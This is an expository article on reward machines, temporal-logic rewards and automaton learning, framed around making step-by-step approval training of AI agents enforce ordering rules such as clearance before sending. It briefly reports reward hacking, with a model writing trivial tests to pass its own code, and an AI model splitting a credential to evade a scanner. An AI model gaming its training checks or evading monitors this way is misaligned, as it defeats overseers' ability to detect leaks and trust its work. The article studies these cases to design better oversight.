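# Reward machines and history-dependent rewards in approval-based training of AI agents

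## Why some rules need a reward that remembers

Reinforcement learning methods train a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. Most of the theory assumes that the reward for a step depends only on the situation at that step. Many ordinary rules, such as "get permission before entering" and "close the door after opening it", break this assumption because they concern the order of events. Since the 1990s, researchers have worked on rewards that depend on the past. This work led to the reward machine, a small finite-state machine that follows events as they occur and gives reward according to the state it is in. Reward machines are relevant to AI safety because some proposals for training AI agents rely on an overseer who scores the agent's work one step at a time, and an overseer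 who looks only at single steps cannot enforce a rule about their order.

### States, actions and returns

The agent's problem is usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP). Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, write it as ⟨S, A, r, p, γ⟩, where S is the set of environment states and A is the set of actions. At each time step t, the agent observes the state sₜ and picks an action aₜ. The environment then moves to a new state sₜ₊₁ with probability p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), and the agent receives the reward r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁). An episode is one run from start to finish. The agent's policy gives the probability of choosing each action in each state.

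The agent's goal is usually the return, the sum of all rewards still to come, with later ones counted for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as an immediate one. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

A reward function with these inputs is Markovian, meaning that it depends on the current state, the action and the next state, and on nothing earlier. The restriction buys a lot. Write Q(s, a) for the best expected return the agent can get after taking action a in state s. The Bellman equation ties each such value to the values one step later:

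Q(s, a) = Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ]

Many standard algorithms solve this equation or approximate its solution. The solution assigns a single number to each pair of state and action, which makes sense only if the reward the agent can still earn does not depend on how it reached s.

### The office rule

Suppose an AI agent does clerical work for a firm. It can read a confidential file, obtain a reviewer's clearance, and send a report to someone outside. The firm's one rule is that after reading a confidential file, the agent may not send anything until it obtains clearance. A clearance covers only the reads that came before it, so the agent needs a new one if it reads a file again.

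Now suppose that an overseer scores each action and sees only the action itself.

| What the agent has done so far | Next action | Does the rule allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | send | yes |
| read | send | no |
| read, clearance | send | yes |
| clearance, read | send | no |
| read, clearance, read | send | no |

The middle column is the same in every row, so the overseer's score has to be the same too. Approving every send lets the leaks through, while refusing every send stops the agent from mailing even harmless documents such as the lunch menu. Reading the report closely would help only in some cases, because the overseer may recognise a confidential figure but a paraphrase can look innocent. The firm's rule also concerns procedure, so sending even a harmless report without clearance breaks it.

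Perhaps the overseer could get the same effect indirectly, by marking down reads or paying a bonus for clearances? This doesn't work either, and the reason takes only a few lines. Suppose that a read always earns R, a clearance C and a send S, whatever came before, and that the agent does each of them once. Every order that obeys the rule should earn a higher return than every order that breaks it. Discounting favours whichever order puts the larger number first, so three comparisons settle the matter:

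- Send, read, clearance obeys the rule and read, send, clearance breaks it. They differ only in whether the send or the read comes first, so S must be larger than R.
- Read, clearance, send obeys it and clearance, read, send breaks it, so R must be larger than C.
- Read, clearance, send obeys it and read, send, clearance breaks it, so C must be larger than S.

No three numbers satisfy all of that. Without discounting things are worse, because all six possible orders then have the same total.

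Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved a much more general result in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. A designer might state a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of histories. They showed that for each of these, there is a task in some environment that no Markovian reward can capture. The office argument is a small instance of this for rankings of histories. Their simplest example is a grid in which the agent should always move in the same direction, whichever that is, while the state records only its position.

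Another of their examples has two states and two actions, and the task is to use each action in exactly one state. Two policies do this. A Markovian reward that makes both of them optimal must make both actions optimal in both states, so the two policies that fail the task by using the same action everywhere are also optimal. The right action in one state depends on what the agent does in the other, and a Markovian reward cannot express that dependence.

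To measure how often this happens, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions, and checked which sets a Markovian reward could express. In nearly all cases the share was below 100%. Random tasks in toy environments are a poor guide to the tasks people care about, so the exact shares matter little, but they suggest that the failures are not confined to contrived cases. Markovian rewards can also fail for reasons other than order in time. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions for when they can express three other classes of task, including those with several objectives and those where the designer cares about risk.

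### Rewards over histories

Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*, posed the problem in the form later work adopted. Their example was a robot that should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if someone had asked for it. The robot's movements fit an MDP, but the reward does not, because a state in which coffee has just arrived looks the same whether or not a request preceded it.

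Their answer was to leave the environment alone and change what the reward takes as input. In a non-Markovian reward decision process (NMRDP), the states, actions and transition probabilities are those of an MDP, and the next state still depends only on the current state and action. The reward, however, is a function of the whole sequence of states so far: at stage n the agent receives R(⟨s₀, …, sₙ⟩). Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018), in *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards*, put the actions into the sequence as well, which suits the office, where the rule is about actions. In their version the reward function is

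R : (S × A)* → ℝ

The star means finite sequences of any length, so R assigns a real number to every finite history of states and actions. The value of a run is the discounted sum of R applied to the first step, the first two steps, the first three, and so on.

Policies have to change along with the reward. If the worth of a send depends on an earlier read, an agent may be unable to choose well from the current state alone, so Bacchus and colleagues let a policy map histories to actions. But even with only three actions, there are about 3.5 billion action sequences of length twenty, and with no limit on length there are infinitely many, so nobody can write out R as a table. Methods built on the Bellman equation also no longer apply directly. Abel and colleagues gave the number of possible histories as one reason for studying Markovian rewards, since it is unclear that an agent could learn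 a fully general history-based reward.

That objection is fair for rewards that depend on the past in arbitrary ways, but it has much less force against the rules people want, most of which use very little of the past. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2006) gives about the smallest possible example. A process has two states, and a condition p is false in the first and true in the second. The agent earns a reward the first time p becomes true and never again. This reward is non-Markovian because the second state sometimes gives a reward and sometimes doesn't. Adding one bit that records whether p has already been true turns the two states into four. Exactly one of the four gives a reward, and it does so on every visit, but the agent can never visit it twice. The result is an ordinary MDP, and an optimal policy for it is also optimal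 for the original problem.

Bacchus and colleagues had already automated this step. They wrote the rewarded behaviour as a formula of temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order in time, and gave an algorithm that attaches to each state only the facts about the past needed to evaluate the formula. The amount of memory required varies widely between formulas. For example, rewarding an agent because a condition held exactly n steps ago requires tracking the condition over the last n steps, which can mean 2ⁿ distinct memories for each state.

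The office rule is a modest example, and there are many others. Brafman and colleagues want a robot to enter restricted areas only after it has acquired permission. Rens and Raskin (2020), in *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs*, mention the fixed sequence of operations in an emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant, and legal procedures in which documents must arrive in a set order. They suggest that such tasks may be more the norm than the exception. This is an opinion rather than a measurement, but ordinary experience with offices makes it plausible.

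The closest match to the office rule comes from computer security, not research on rewards. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) describes a monitor that forbids a program to send messages once it has read a file. The monitor has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and halts any program that tries to send a message in the second state. Unlike the office rule, it has no clearance step. A reward is weaker than such a monitor because it makes the forbidden act less attractive to a learning agent but does not stop it. Both need the same single bit of memory, however. More recently, Adalat and Belardinelli's *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) turns temporal-logic formulas into monitors that give the agent graded feedback during an episode, whereas most earlier methods indicated only whether the formula was satisfied.

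### Markovian for whom?

Whether a rule is "non-Markovian" depends on both the rule and what counts as the state. Toro Icarte and colleagues make this point about reward machines, whose rewards may be non-Markovian relative to the environment's states but are Markovian once each state is paired with the machine's own state. In the office example, we can add one fact to the state, whether a read is still waiting for clearance. A read sets it to yes, and a clearance sets it back to no. A send is then acceptable exactly when the answer is no, which matches every row of the table above. If the firm's filing system had shown this fact on the overseer's screen from the beginning, nobody would have noticed a problem.

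*Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) follows common practice in defining a language model's state as the prompt plus every token (word or piece of a word) it has generated so far. The paper analyses single responses, but the definition extends naturally to an agent that uses tools over many turns, whose state would be the whole transcript of instructions, actions and results. Every history-dependent reward is then trivially Markovian, because the state contains the history. The agent in the office can find the read by looking back through its transcript, provided that nothing has dropped out of it.

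An overseer who sees one step at a time has no memory of earlier steps, even though the agent may have all the memory the rule requires. Much of the literature on non-Markovian reward is about agents that cannot tell which situation they are in, but in step-by-step approval the overseer's lack of memory is the more pressing problem. The need for that memory is practical. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model that split a credential into two fragments to get past a scanner, and reports that the company responded to such incidents with a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions.

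One remedy is to give the overseer the full transcript at every step, which is probably fine for short jobs. But an agent that works for days produces a very long transcript, and the overseer would have to search it again at every send to recover a fact that fits in one bit. Updating that bit as the agent works is more efficient, at least for rules simple enough to allow it.

### Training on approval

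In approval-based training, an overseer scores each step the agent takes, and that score is the training reward. The overseer can be a person, a model of human preferences or another AI system. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) develops a version in which the score includes the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, while training credits each action only with the score of its own step. The agent therefore learns to plan ahead only in ways that make sense to the overseer. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces any sequence of actions that ends in a high return, including sequences that no human understands well enough to judge.

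The harm to be prevented is multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want. Farquhar and colleagues call it multi-step when the agent follows an undesired strategy over several steps, and at least two of those steps are jointly necessary for the high return but individually insufficient. In one of their experiments, a language model wrote the tests for a programming problem and then the code that had to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that almost any code would pass.

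Leaking a confidential file has much the same structure. Reading the file and sending a report are each harmless alone, but together they make a leak. The agent does not have to plan this. Even if it has no interest in its own future rewards, it may read the file because reading earns approval, and a few steps later send the report because sending earns approval. Removing the incentive to scheme over many steps would not help here, since the overseer approved each step separately and had no way to know that together they would make a leak.

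Can approval use the memory that the office rule needs and still be a score for single steps? What new ways would that memory give an agent to earn approval it should not get, and how much would it weaken the guarantee that training never rewards the agent for steering its own future?

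## Writing an ordering rule as a formula or a machine

Someone has to define a memory before an overseer can use it. This is easy for the office rule, which needs only one bit, but firms have many rules, and Thiébaux and colleagues warn that building the enlarged set of states by hand can be very difficult in general. Researchers have therefore automated most of the work. The designer names the events that matter, writes the rule as a formula about them, translates the formula into a finite automaton, attaches rewards, and pairs the result with the environment. A designer who can already picture the machine may skip the formula and draw the machine directly, an approach popular since Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018.

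### Naming the events

The state of an office contains thousands of details, and a rule about order concerns only a few of them. The designer picks a finite set P of event names, here {read, clear, send}, where "clear" means obtaining a reviewer's clearance. An event detector (most papers call it a labelling function) then works out which of these events occurred at each step:

L : S × A × S → 2^P

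Here 2^P is the set of all subsets of P, so a step can contain several events or none. L returns {read} if the agent opens the payroll file and the empty set if it opens the lunch menu.

The formula and the machine receive information about the world only through L, so every later step depends on it. Usually a programmer writes L by hand. In *Do It for HER*, Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026) object that this code is a black box, which makes errors more likely, makes it harder to reuse work between tasks, and hides part of the rule from anyone who reads only the formula. They replace bare event names with conditions that a general-purpose solver can check. In their warehouse example, a robot has found the right box when (x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)² < r², the box's ID is H123, and it weighs less than 10. In the office example, "read" might become "the agent opened a file whose classification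 level is at least 3". Such conditions can make formulas undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case, so they use only a safer part of the language.

### The rule in temporal logic

LTLf is a temporal logic for finite histories. Its formulas combine event names with the connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), and with a few operators about time.

| Formula | Name | When it is true at step t |
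|---|---|---|
| X φ | next | there is a step t + 1, and φ is true there |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ is true at t or some later step, and φ is true at every step from t until then |
| F φ | eventually | φ is true at t or some later step |
| G φ | always | φ is true at t and at every later step |
| φ W ψ | weak until | either φ U ψ or G φ is true |

Only X and U are basic. F φ is short for "true U φ", and G φ is short for ¬F¬φ. The office rule then takes one line:

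G(read → (¬send W clear))

The formula means that whenever the agent reads a confidential file, it sends nothing until it obtains clearance. The history "read, clear, send" satisfies the formula, but "read, clear, read, send" does not, because the agent sends after the second read without obtaining clearance again.

The formula uses W rather than U because U would require a clearance to follow every read eventually, so an agent that read a file and then stopped without obtaining clearance would break the rule. The formula also assumes one event per step. If a single action could both read a file and obtain clearance, the formula would treat the new read as already cleared, which is probably not what the firm wants.

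Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017), in *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)*, prefer a richer logic called LDLf. It adds regular expressions, which are patterns built from sequence (;), choice (+) and repetition (*). The formula [ρ]φ means that φ is true at the end of every stretch of history, starting now, that matches the pattern ρ. Let ff stand for "false". Since ff is never true, [ρ]ff holds only if no stretch matches ρ at all, and the office rule becomes

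[true*; read; (¬clear)*; send] ff

That is, the history never contains a read, then any number of steps without clearance, then a send. Some people will find this easier to check than the LTLf version, because it describes the violation itself.

One of their own examples shows why checking matters. In English, the rule is that a robot must have permission before it enters a restricted area. Their formula is

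⟨((¬restricted)*; permission; (¬restricted)*; restricted)*; (¬restricted)*⟩ end

The angle brackets mean some matching stretch exists, and "end" means it runs to the end of the history. Each pass through the outer loop contains one permission and one entry, so every entry needs its own permission. The English sentence is ambiguous about whether one permission covers several entries. In the office, one clearance covers any number of sends until the next read, so a designer who copied this pattern would get a stricter rule than the firm's.

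### When the reward arrives

A formula separates good histories from bad ones, but an agent in training needs a numerical reward at every step. A common convention gives a reward of 1 whenever the history so far satisfies the formula. This works for "deliver the coffee" but works badly for the office rule, which an idle agent always satisfies. At a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that does nothing forever would collect 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, the highest possible total.

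It is often easier to write the reward in a logic that looks backwards. The past-tense logic that Bacchus and colleagues used has an operator S, "since": φ S ψ means that ψ was true at some point and φ has been true at every step after it. A send breaks the office rule exactly when

send ∧ (¬clear S read)

is true, and the formula becomes true at the very step where the penalty belongs. A designer can attach −10 to this formula, attach other numbers to other formulas, and pay at each step the sum of the numbers whose formulas are true.

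Thiébaux and colleagues found a way to keep the future-looking style and still say when the reward arrives. Their language, $FLTL, contains a special symbol $ that means "the reward is received now". The formula ¬p W (p ∧ $), for instance, pays only the first time p becomes true. (They write their weak until as U.) To mark the improper sends in the office, one could write

G(read → ((send → $) W clear))

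and attach −10 to it. From each read onwards, every send triggers the payment until a clearance comes.

The computer can apply the formula above, f, without storing the history. After each step, it rewrites the current formula into what that formula still requires of the future, a technique called progression. While no read is waiting for clearance, f stays the same. A read changes it to f ∧ ((send → $) W clear), and a clearance changes it back to f. If a send occurs while the longer formula is in force, keeping that formula true requires giving the agent the −10 reward. The computer only has to remember which of the two formulas is current.

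$FLTL also allows faulty reward rules. The formula X p → $ requires a reward now if p will be true at the next step, which nobody can know yet. Another formula might require a reward for every p or else for every ¬p, without specifying which. Thiébaux and colleagues exclude such formulas and give simple patterns that are guaranteed to be safe. They expect common sense to be enough to avoid the problem in routine cases. This seems right for ordering rules, since they concern what has already happened.

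### From formula to automaton

A deterministic finite automaton has a finite set of states, one of which is the starting state. It reads the history one step at a time, and the current state and the step's events determine the next state. Some states are accepting, and the automaton accepts a history if the automaton is in one of them after the last step. The automaton for the office rule has three states: no read is waiting, a read is waiting, and the rule is broken. The first two are accepting.

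Software can produce the automaton from the formula. In the method that Brafman and colleagues use, each state of a preliminary automaton is a set of subformulas that the rest of the history must satisfy. This automaton is nondeterministic, meaning the same events can lead to different states. A standard construction makes it deterministic by tracking all the possible states at once, and another merges equivalent states. The smallest deterministic automaton for a formula is unique, so different formulas for the same rule produce the same machine. This provides a useful check on a formula drafted by a person or a language model.

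### The reward machine

Toro Icarte and colleagues define a simple reward machine over a set of events P as a tuple

⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩

U is a finite set of machine states, and u₀ is the starting state. F is a set of terminal states, which end the episode. The function δᵤ takes a machine state and the events of the current step and returns the next machine state. The function δᵣ takes the same two inputs and returns a numerical reward. In the general version, δᵣ takes only the machine state and returns a reward function over S × A × S, so the reward can also depend on details of the environment that have no event name.

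An LTLf automaton is a special case with only two possible rewards, as Olivieri and colleagues point out. The firm wants finer distinctions. Suppose that a report drawing on a confidential file is worth more to it than one that doesn't, and that reviewers' time costs something. The machine then has five states:

- u0: nothing read
- u1: read, not cleared
- u2: read and cleared
- uF: sent properly (terminal)
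- uX: rule broken (terminal)

Each cell below gives the next state and the reward.

| Current state | read | clear | send |
|---|---|---|---|
| u0 | u1, 0 | u0, 0 | uF, +1 |
| u1 | u1, 0 | u2, −0.5 | uX, −10 |
| u2 | u1, 0 | u2, 0 | uF, +3 |

Any other action leaves the machine in its current state and earns 0. The discount factor is 0.9. The machine moves from u2 back to u1 because a clearance covers only the reads before it.

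Here are two histories made of the same three actions.

| Step | Event | Machine state | Reward | Discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | read | u0 → u1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | clear | u1 → u2 | −0.5 | −0.45 |
| 2 | send | u2 → uF | +3 | +2.43 |
| | | | **Return** | **1.98** |
| 0 | clear | u0 → u0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | read | u0 → u1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | send | u1 → uX | −10 | −8.10 |
| | | | **Return** | **−8.10** |

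The machine can distinguish sequences of actions that follow the ordering rule from those that break it, which fixed scores could not do, because the reward for a send depends on the machine's state.

The returns for other histories also match what the firm would want. Sending a harmless report straight away returns 1, which is less than the agent gets by reading the file and going through review. Reading a second file after the first clearance, getting a new clearance and then sending returns about 1.15. A third round lowers the return to about 0.48, so these rewards give an agent no reason to browse the archive.

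The penalty of −10 is much larger than a perfect optimiser would need. From u1, the lawful route has a discounted return of −0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.2, so any reward below 2.2 for an improper send would make clearance the better choice. The larger penalty leaves a margin for agents that learn imperfectly.

### The product process

The last step pairs the machine with the environment. The state of the product process is a pair ⟨s, u⟩ of environment state and machine state. When the agent takes action a, the environment moves to s′ with its usual probability, and the machine then moves to the one state its transition function allows:

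p′(⟨s′, u′⟩ | ⟨s, u⟩, a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise

The reward for the step is δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)). It is Markovian because it depends only on the current pair ⟨s, u⟩, the action and the next environment state. The Bellman equation therefore holds again, with ⟨s, u⟩ in place of s. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that any policy for the product has the same expected return in the product as in the original process with the machine attached. Any standard learning algorithm can therefore run on the product, although algorithms that use the machine's structure learn faster.

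The agent's policy has to take u as an input as well, since s alone may not show whether a send is allowed.

A second rule gets a second machine, and the state becomes a triple. Brafman and colleagues count it as an advantage of their construction that a designer can add a rule without rebuilding the earlier machines. They also say that if the existing process is as small as possible, adding a minimal automaton produces a process that is also as small as possible.

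### How much memory a rule needs

A reward machine needs different states for two histories only if some continuation must be rewarded differently after one than after the other. This idea underlies the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about automata, and lets a designer work out the smallest machine before drawing it.

A send should earn 1 after the empty history and 3 after the history (read, clear), so the machine needs separate states for them, u0 and u2. If the firm gave the same reward for every proper send, these two states would merge, leaving only the single bit from the original rule. Every continuation earns the same after (read, clear) as after (read, read, clear, clear), so both histories lead to u2. The machine does not record how many files the agent read, which ones, or when. By the same test, uF and uX could be one state, because no rewards follow either, but keeping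 them separate helps anyone who wants to count violations.

Only continuations that can happen count. In an example from Thiébaux and colleagues, the agent earns a reward if condition q is true now and condition p was true two steps ago. But if p becomes true while q is false, q can never become true afterwards, so the smallest equivalent process stops tracking the past at that point. Likewise, once the firm has permanently closed the agent's outbox, what the agent read no longer matters.

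A machine can become very large when a rule has many independent parts. Suppose the firm has ten clients, and reading a client's files requires a clearance from that client. The machine must track one bit per client, and any combination of bits can occur, so it needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states just to track which clearances are outstanding, and each additional client doubles that number.

How bad this is depends on what the machine is for. An algorithm that stores a separate value for every pair of environment state and machine state needs 1,024 copies of the environment. But storing and updating ten bits is easy, and an overseer who consults the memory at each step needs nothing more. One of the translations that Thiébaux and colleagues describe also stores the memory as bits. It adds one variable for each fact about the past and relies on the solver to ignore variables that stop mattering. Their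 own method builds only the states that the solver visits.

Translating a short formula can produce a very large automaton. For an LTLf or LDLf formula of length n, the nondeterministic automaton can have a number of states exponential in n, because its states are sets of subformulas. Making it deterministic can add a second exponential, because the new states are sets of those sets. If the bound were exactly 2 to the power 2ⁿ, a formula of length 5 could need about 4 billion states. Brafman and colleagues stress that this is the worst case and that the result is usually manageable. Past-tense formulas avoid the second exponential, because the automaton only has to record which subformulas are true of the history so far. The past tense is therefore a sensible default for rules about what must come before what, which are most of the rules an overseer would want.

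### What finite machines can and cannot express

A reward machine with one state can express any Markovian reward. With more states, Toro Icarte and colleagues explain, a machine can make the reward depend on any differences between histories that can be detected with a finite set of regular expressions. LDLf can express the same rules. LTLf and the past-tense logic are slightly weaker and cannot express some rules that involve counting in cycles. For example, suppose that an auditor's signature is required on every second report and is optional on the others. A machine needs only one bit to track whether the next report is odd or even, but no LTLf formula over these events expresses the rule.

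A finite machine cannot count without limit, so it cannot represent a version of the office rule in which each send uses up one clearance and the agent may stock up on clearances in advance. A history with seven unused clearances and one with eight need different states, because the rule allows eight sends in a row only after the second. The same holds for any two different numbers of unused clearances, so no finite number of states is enough.

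Toro Icarte and colleagues left such rules to future work, noting that they require an external memory. Pushdown reward machines use a stack for this, a memory of unlimited size in which the machine can add or remove only the top item. For the changed office rule, the machine would add a token for each clearance and remove one for each send. Another approach builds rewards on the Runtime Monitoring Language, a notation for checking the behaviour of running programs, whose specifications can carry data such as counters. In practice, capping the count is often enough. If the firm lets nobody hold more than twenty clearances, 21 states can track the balance.

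Memory fixes only some of the limitations of Markovian rewards. It helps with the two-state task from Abel and colleagues in which the agent must use each action in exactly one state, since a machine can record what the agent did in one state and check it against what it does in the other. In another of their counterexamples, the only acceptable policy takes one action in the left state and the other action in the right state. Bowling and colleagues note in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) that no Markovian reward can rank this policy differently from a rival that differs only in the right state, because neither policy ever reaches that state. This limitation seems unimportant, since the two policies behave identically. Some of Skalse and Abate's examples in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* are modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does, and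 a record of events doesn't contain that information.

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective. It counts one as able to express another if, in every environment, the first can produce every ranking of policies that the second can. The paper settles all 289 ordered pairs and concludes that no option is both highly expressive and easy to optimise with current methods. Reward machines and temporal logic can each express rankings that the other cannot, and both gaps occur in the office.

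A single temporal-logic formula is either true or false of a history, so in a deterministic environment it cannot strictly rank three deterministic policies. The firm wants to rank a reviewed report above a harmless one, and a harmless one above a leak. The machine does this by giving a return of 1.98 for the reviewed report, 1 for the harmless one and −9 for the leak (read, send). Several formulas with numbers attached would also work.

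A policy's value under a reward machine changes smoothly as the policy changes, but under a temporal logic formula it can jump. Suppose an agent works forever and has a 0.1% chance of breaking a rule at each step. It is certain to break the rule eventually, so the formula "never break the rule" gives it a value of 0, while an agent that never breaks the rule gets 1. A reward machine that subtracts 10 for the first violation and then stops, with a discount factor of 0.9, lowers the agent's expected return by only about 0.1. A discounted reward machine can therefore only express "never" as a finite penalty. For jobs that end, the formula's value also changes smoothly. Over 100 steps, the same agent has about a 10% chance of breaking the rule, and this chance shrinks smoothly as the agent gets more careful.

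A firm may also want the agent to succeed in at least half of all episodes and not care about any improvement beyond that. The results of Subramani and colleagues show that no reward on histories can express such a threshold, with or without a machine, because the agent can always raise its expected reward by succeeding more often. The whole comparison covers only policies that choose actions from the current environment state, whereas an agent that follows ordering rules would usually have memory. Subramani and colleagues say that many of the results, but not all, carry over to policies with memory.

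### When the order says too much

A designer can also require more ordering than the task needs. For example, a designer might turn the office procedure into a script (read the file, get clearance, send the report) and reward the agent for completing it. An agent that only has to mail the lunch menu would then need to open a confidential file first to be rewarded. The formula earlier in this section avoids this problem because it specifies only what must not happen.

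*Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a needlessly strict order hurts an agent's performance. The agents moved around 41-by-41 grids in CraftWorld, a simple environment modeled on Minecraft. One task was to build a bridge, either from wood and iron in a factory or from wood and grass in a toolshed. A sequential plan fixes every step, for example wood, then grass, then toolshed. A partial-order plan requires the agent to collect wood and grass before going to the toolshed, but in either order. A maximally permissive machine accepts every partial-order plan that reaches the goal, so the agent can also choose which kind of bridge to build.

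They proved that, from every starting point, the best policy under the permissive machine is at least as good as the best policy under a machine built from a single partial-order plan. That policy is in turn at least as good as the best one under a single sequential plan. This is because whatever the agent can do under a stricter machine, it can also do under a looser one.

To test this, they trained agents for 10 million steps on each of ten maps for each of three tasks. Agents with the permissive machine earned the highest rewards on all three tasks, and those with single partial-order plans did better than those with sequential ones. On one map, where the agent had to collect either gold or a gem, the agent with the permissive machine collected the gem and finished in 60 steps. An agent whose machine required reaching the gold by a rope bridge took 63 steps. An agent whose machine required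 an iron bridge still couldn't finish the task after training. This failure is much more serious than taking three extra steps, because the iron-bridge machine described a valid way to do the task.

Agents with permissive machines had more flexibility but took longer to settle on a policy, particularly in the gold-or-gem task. In the worst case, the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of actions available to the planner. Varricchione and colleagues recommend their method when the quality of the final policy matters most.

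Dropping ordering constraints is riskier for safety rules than it was in CraftWorld, where the order was only a means to an end and dropping unnecessary constraints could do no harm. The office rule exists to enforce the order of clearance and sending, so a machine that dropped that order would be worthless. The designer has to know which parts of a procedure the firm cares about, and written procedures rarely include this information.

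The permissive machine is guaranteed to allow the best possible policy only if the events named at the start cover every stage that such a policy passes through. If nobody had named the event of collecting grass, the machine would not have included the rope bridge, and an agent that built one would have earned no reward.

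## Learning the rule when nobody can write it down

An experienced reviewer may recognise a bad sequence of actions without being able to state the rule it breaks. She can explain why a particular report should not have been sent, perhaps by pointing to something that happened an hour earlier, but any general rule she wrote would probably miss many cases. Researchers have tried several ways of inferring the rule from judgements like hers.

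| Method | What people supply | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Automaton learning | verdicts on histories, most of which an algorithm picks | a reward machine |
| Learning blame from verdicts | verdicts on many recorded histories | a neural network that assigns a cost to each step |
| Drafting by a language model | a description in ordinary English | a reward machine, often with code for the event detector |
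| Reading the whole transcript | instructions for a judge model | a score for each step, with no separate memory |

### Asking about chosen histories

Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, learns an unknown finite automaton by asking a teacher two kinds of question. In a membership query, the algorithm presents a sequence of events and asks for the correct output. In an equivalence query, it presents a complete candidate machine and asks whether the machine is right. If it isn't, the teacher must supply a counterexample, a sequence on which the candidate gives the wrong output. Rens and Raskin apply the algorithm to reward machines, with rewards as the outputs.

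In the office, the reviewer can be the teacher, with her verdict on the latest action as the output. The algorithm fills in a table with a row for each history so far and a column for each possible next event.

| History so far | then read | then clear | then send |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | fine | fine | fine |
| clear | fine | fine | fine |
| send | fine | fine | fine |
| read | fine | fine | **bad** |
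| read, read | fine | fine | **bad** |
| read, clear | fine | fine | fine |
| read, send | fine | fine | **bad** |

The algorithm starts with the first four rows. The row for "read" differs from the row for "nothing", so the machine needs at least two states. The algorithm then extends "read" by each of the three events, which gives the last three rows. Each of these matches an existing row, so every event in a known state leads to a known state. The algorithm can now build a machine from the reviewer's 21 verdicts, without the reviewer ever having stated the rule. The machine has two states, "nothing waiting" and "a read is waiting", which correspond to the single bit in the original office rule.

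The equivalence query is necessary because the table can look complete too early. Suppose the firm wants two clearances after every read. A send after "read, clear" is bad, so the row for "read, clear" looks the same as the row for "read". The algorithm builds a two-state machine in which a clearance has no effect, and an agent that has read one file is never allowed to send again. The history "read, clear, clear, send" is a counterexample, because the reviewer accepts it and the machine does not. The algorithm then adds a column for "clear, then send", which separates "read" from "read, clear" and lets the algorithm add the missing third state.

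This mistake would be easy to overlook in practice because the faulty machine never approves anything it should refuse. A reviewer who only watches for leaks would never find the counterexample.

A person can answer an equivalence query only if the machine is small enough to check by eye. Rens and Raskin approximate the answer by conformance testing, which tries a set of test histories. A finite set is enough if the number of states has a known upper limit, but the set may be large. With three possible events, there are 59,049 histories of length ten. Rens and Raskin also get counterexamples from the agent's experience. If the current machine predicts a high enough return, the agent acts on it until it receives a reward that differs from the machine's output.

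In their setting, the agent learns about rewards from the environment, so it has to produce each history to find out what reward that history earns. This can take many attempts when actions are unreliable, and the agent must always be able to return to the start. An overseer can instead judge a written description of a history, even one that never happened. This saves a great deal of work, but people may judge a written case differently from one they see happen.

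Rens and Raskin tested the method on two toy problems. In one, an agent on a grid had to find a treasure map, get equipment or hire a guide, fetch the treasure and sell it, while between 5% and 25% of its moves failed. The agent learned the exact reward machine in every trial, after an average of roughly 240 to 340 attempts at membership queries. In the other, the agent pressed a button and then looked for a cookie in one of two rooms, and each trial took about a second. Rens and Raskin expect larger machines to need smarter exploration.

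The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of states, but it can still be too large when a machine has many states. The firm with ten clients needed 1,024 states to track which clearances were outstanding. Its machine has 21 events (ten kinds of read, ten kinds of clearance, and send), so the finished table must cover 1,024 × 21 = 21,504 pairs of state and event, and no reviewer will give several verdicts for each pair. A reviewer could teach the rule for one client and let the firm copy the machine ten times, but she would have to know that the clients are independent, which is part of the rule she supposedly could not state.

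The basic algorithm also assumes every answer is correct. If a tired reviewer calls one harmless send bad, the table can gain a row that matches no other, and the machine gets a state it shouldn't have. A different problem arises when the list of events omits a distinction the reviewer relies on. Suppose a clearance counts only if it comes from someone outside the agent's own team, but the event detector reports every clearance as "clear". The reviewer will then give different verdicts on the same sequence of recorded events, and no machine over these events can fit her answers.

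If the reviewer has no time for questions, a program can search for a reward machine that fits recorded histories. As Rens and Raskin describe it, an earlier method by Toro Icarte and colleagues finds the machine that best predicts a set of recorded runs, and searches again with more runs when the machine makes a wrong prediction. But the recorded runs may not include the informative cases. If every agent in the firm's logs obtained clearance after reading a file, nobody can tell from the logs whether clearance was necessary.

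### Finding the step to blame

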